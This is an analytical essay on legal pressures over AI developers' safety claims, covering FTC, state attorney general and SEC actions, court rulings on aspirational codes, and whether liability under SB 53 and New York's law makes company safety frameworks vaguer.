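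On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and opening one is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC can compel companies to produce internal documents and written answers under oath, which would let it compare what they told the public with what their staff told each other.

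State attorneys general have similar powers and have started to use them against OpenAI. On 4 August 2026 a coalition of them wrote to the company about the Hugging Face break-in. In the letter, published as Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued a subpoena, as Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced that month. Unlike the letter, a subpoena can be enforced by a court, and Alabama needed no frontier AI law to issue one.

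The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Altman, opens with "Not so", apparently in reply to a statement on the company's web page about parental controls. It presents only one side's allegations, but if the case proceeds, the state can demand internal records relevant to them.

Securities law protects investors from false claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases when overseas workers were making them by hand. Nate was a private company, so a developer doesn't need to be listed on a stock exchange to face such a case. A claim to be "committed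 to safety" is much harder to prove false than the claims in these cases, which concerned what a product could do and which investigators can test.

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company can avoid liability for a false statement by not making one. A participant in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong argued that a company would be safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews or posts. Companies that have to say something can choose wording that is hard to breach, such as "may" or "as appropriate".

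American courts have given companies some reason to keep their promises vague. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders whose chief executive had resigned after breaching the company's ethics code. The judges held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't imply that everyone obeys it. Massey Energy, by contrast, had backed its claims about mine safety with accident rates. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, a court let its shareholders' case go ahead, and the case settled for $265 million. A lawyer who knew both cases would advise a client to leave out the numbers that an observer most needs.

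Research on company forecasts also supports the objection that legal liability discourages disclosure. In 1995 Congress gave American companies more protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and pharmaceutical companies then issued more forecasts. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

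Liability can also lead companies to disclose bad news, since hiding it risks a lawsuit. Skinner (1994) found that companies gave advance warning of about a quarter of their very disappointing quarterly results, and of fewer than a tenth of their other results. But companies have to report earnings eventually. Without a similar duty to report safety failures, a company has less reason to expect that the bad news will come out anyway.

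The weakening of safety frameworks is poor evidence for or against the objection that legal duties lead companies to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits the objection. But it gave competition as its reason, and xAI had replaced firm promises with "may" in August 2025, before the governor signed the bill. xAI's lawyers could still have been preparing for the law, since the bill was already before the legislature. To separate the effects of the law and competition, an observer could count firm and weak verbs in each framework before and after January 2026, and compare companies above the $500 million revenue threshold with those below it. With only about a dozen frameworks, the result would be suggestive at best.

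SB 53 limits how much legal risk can reduce what companies disclose. A large developer can decline an interview, but it must publish a framework and a report on each new model. The good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to be required to publish a framework. That gives lawyers little reason to weaken a document that customers and governments read, but it also gives executives little reason to follow it.

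If the state can penalise false reports of progress, companies will probably make fewer promises or vaguer ones. This objection is strongest for promises that no law requires, such as a pledge to give a set share of computing power to safety research. The public would lose some real commitments, along with some that companies never meant to keep. The remaining promises would be better evidence, because outsiders have more reason to believe a company that says "we ran every test" when lying could lead to a lawsuit and financial penalties.

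A law can address vague wording in compulsory documents more directly by setting a minimum level of detail. New York will be the first to try this, when its requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most large developers will have to publish a framework in both New York and California, so observers can see whether they write a more precise one for New York or publish the same text in both states and wait for a regulator to object.
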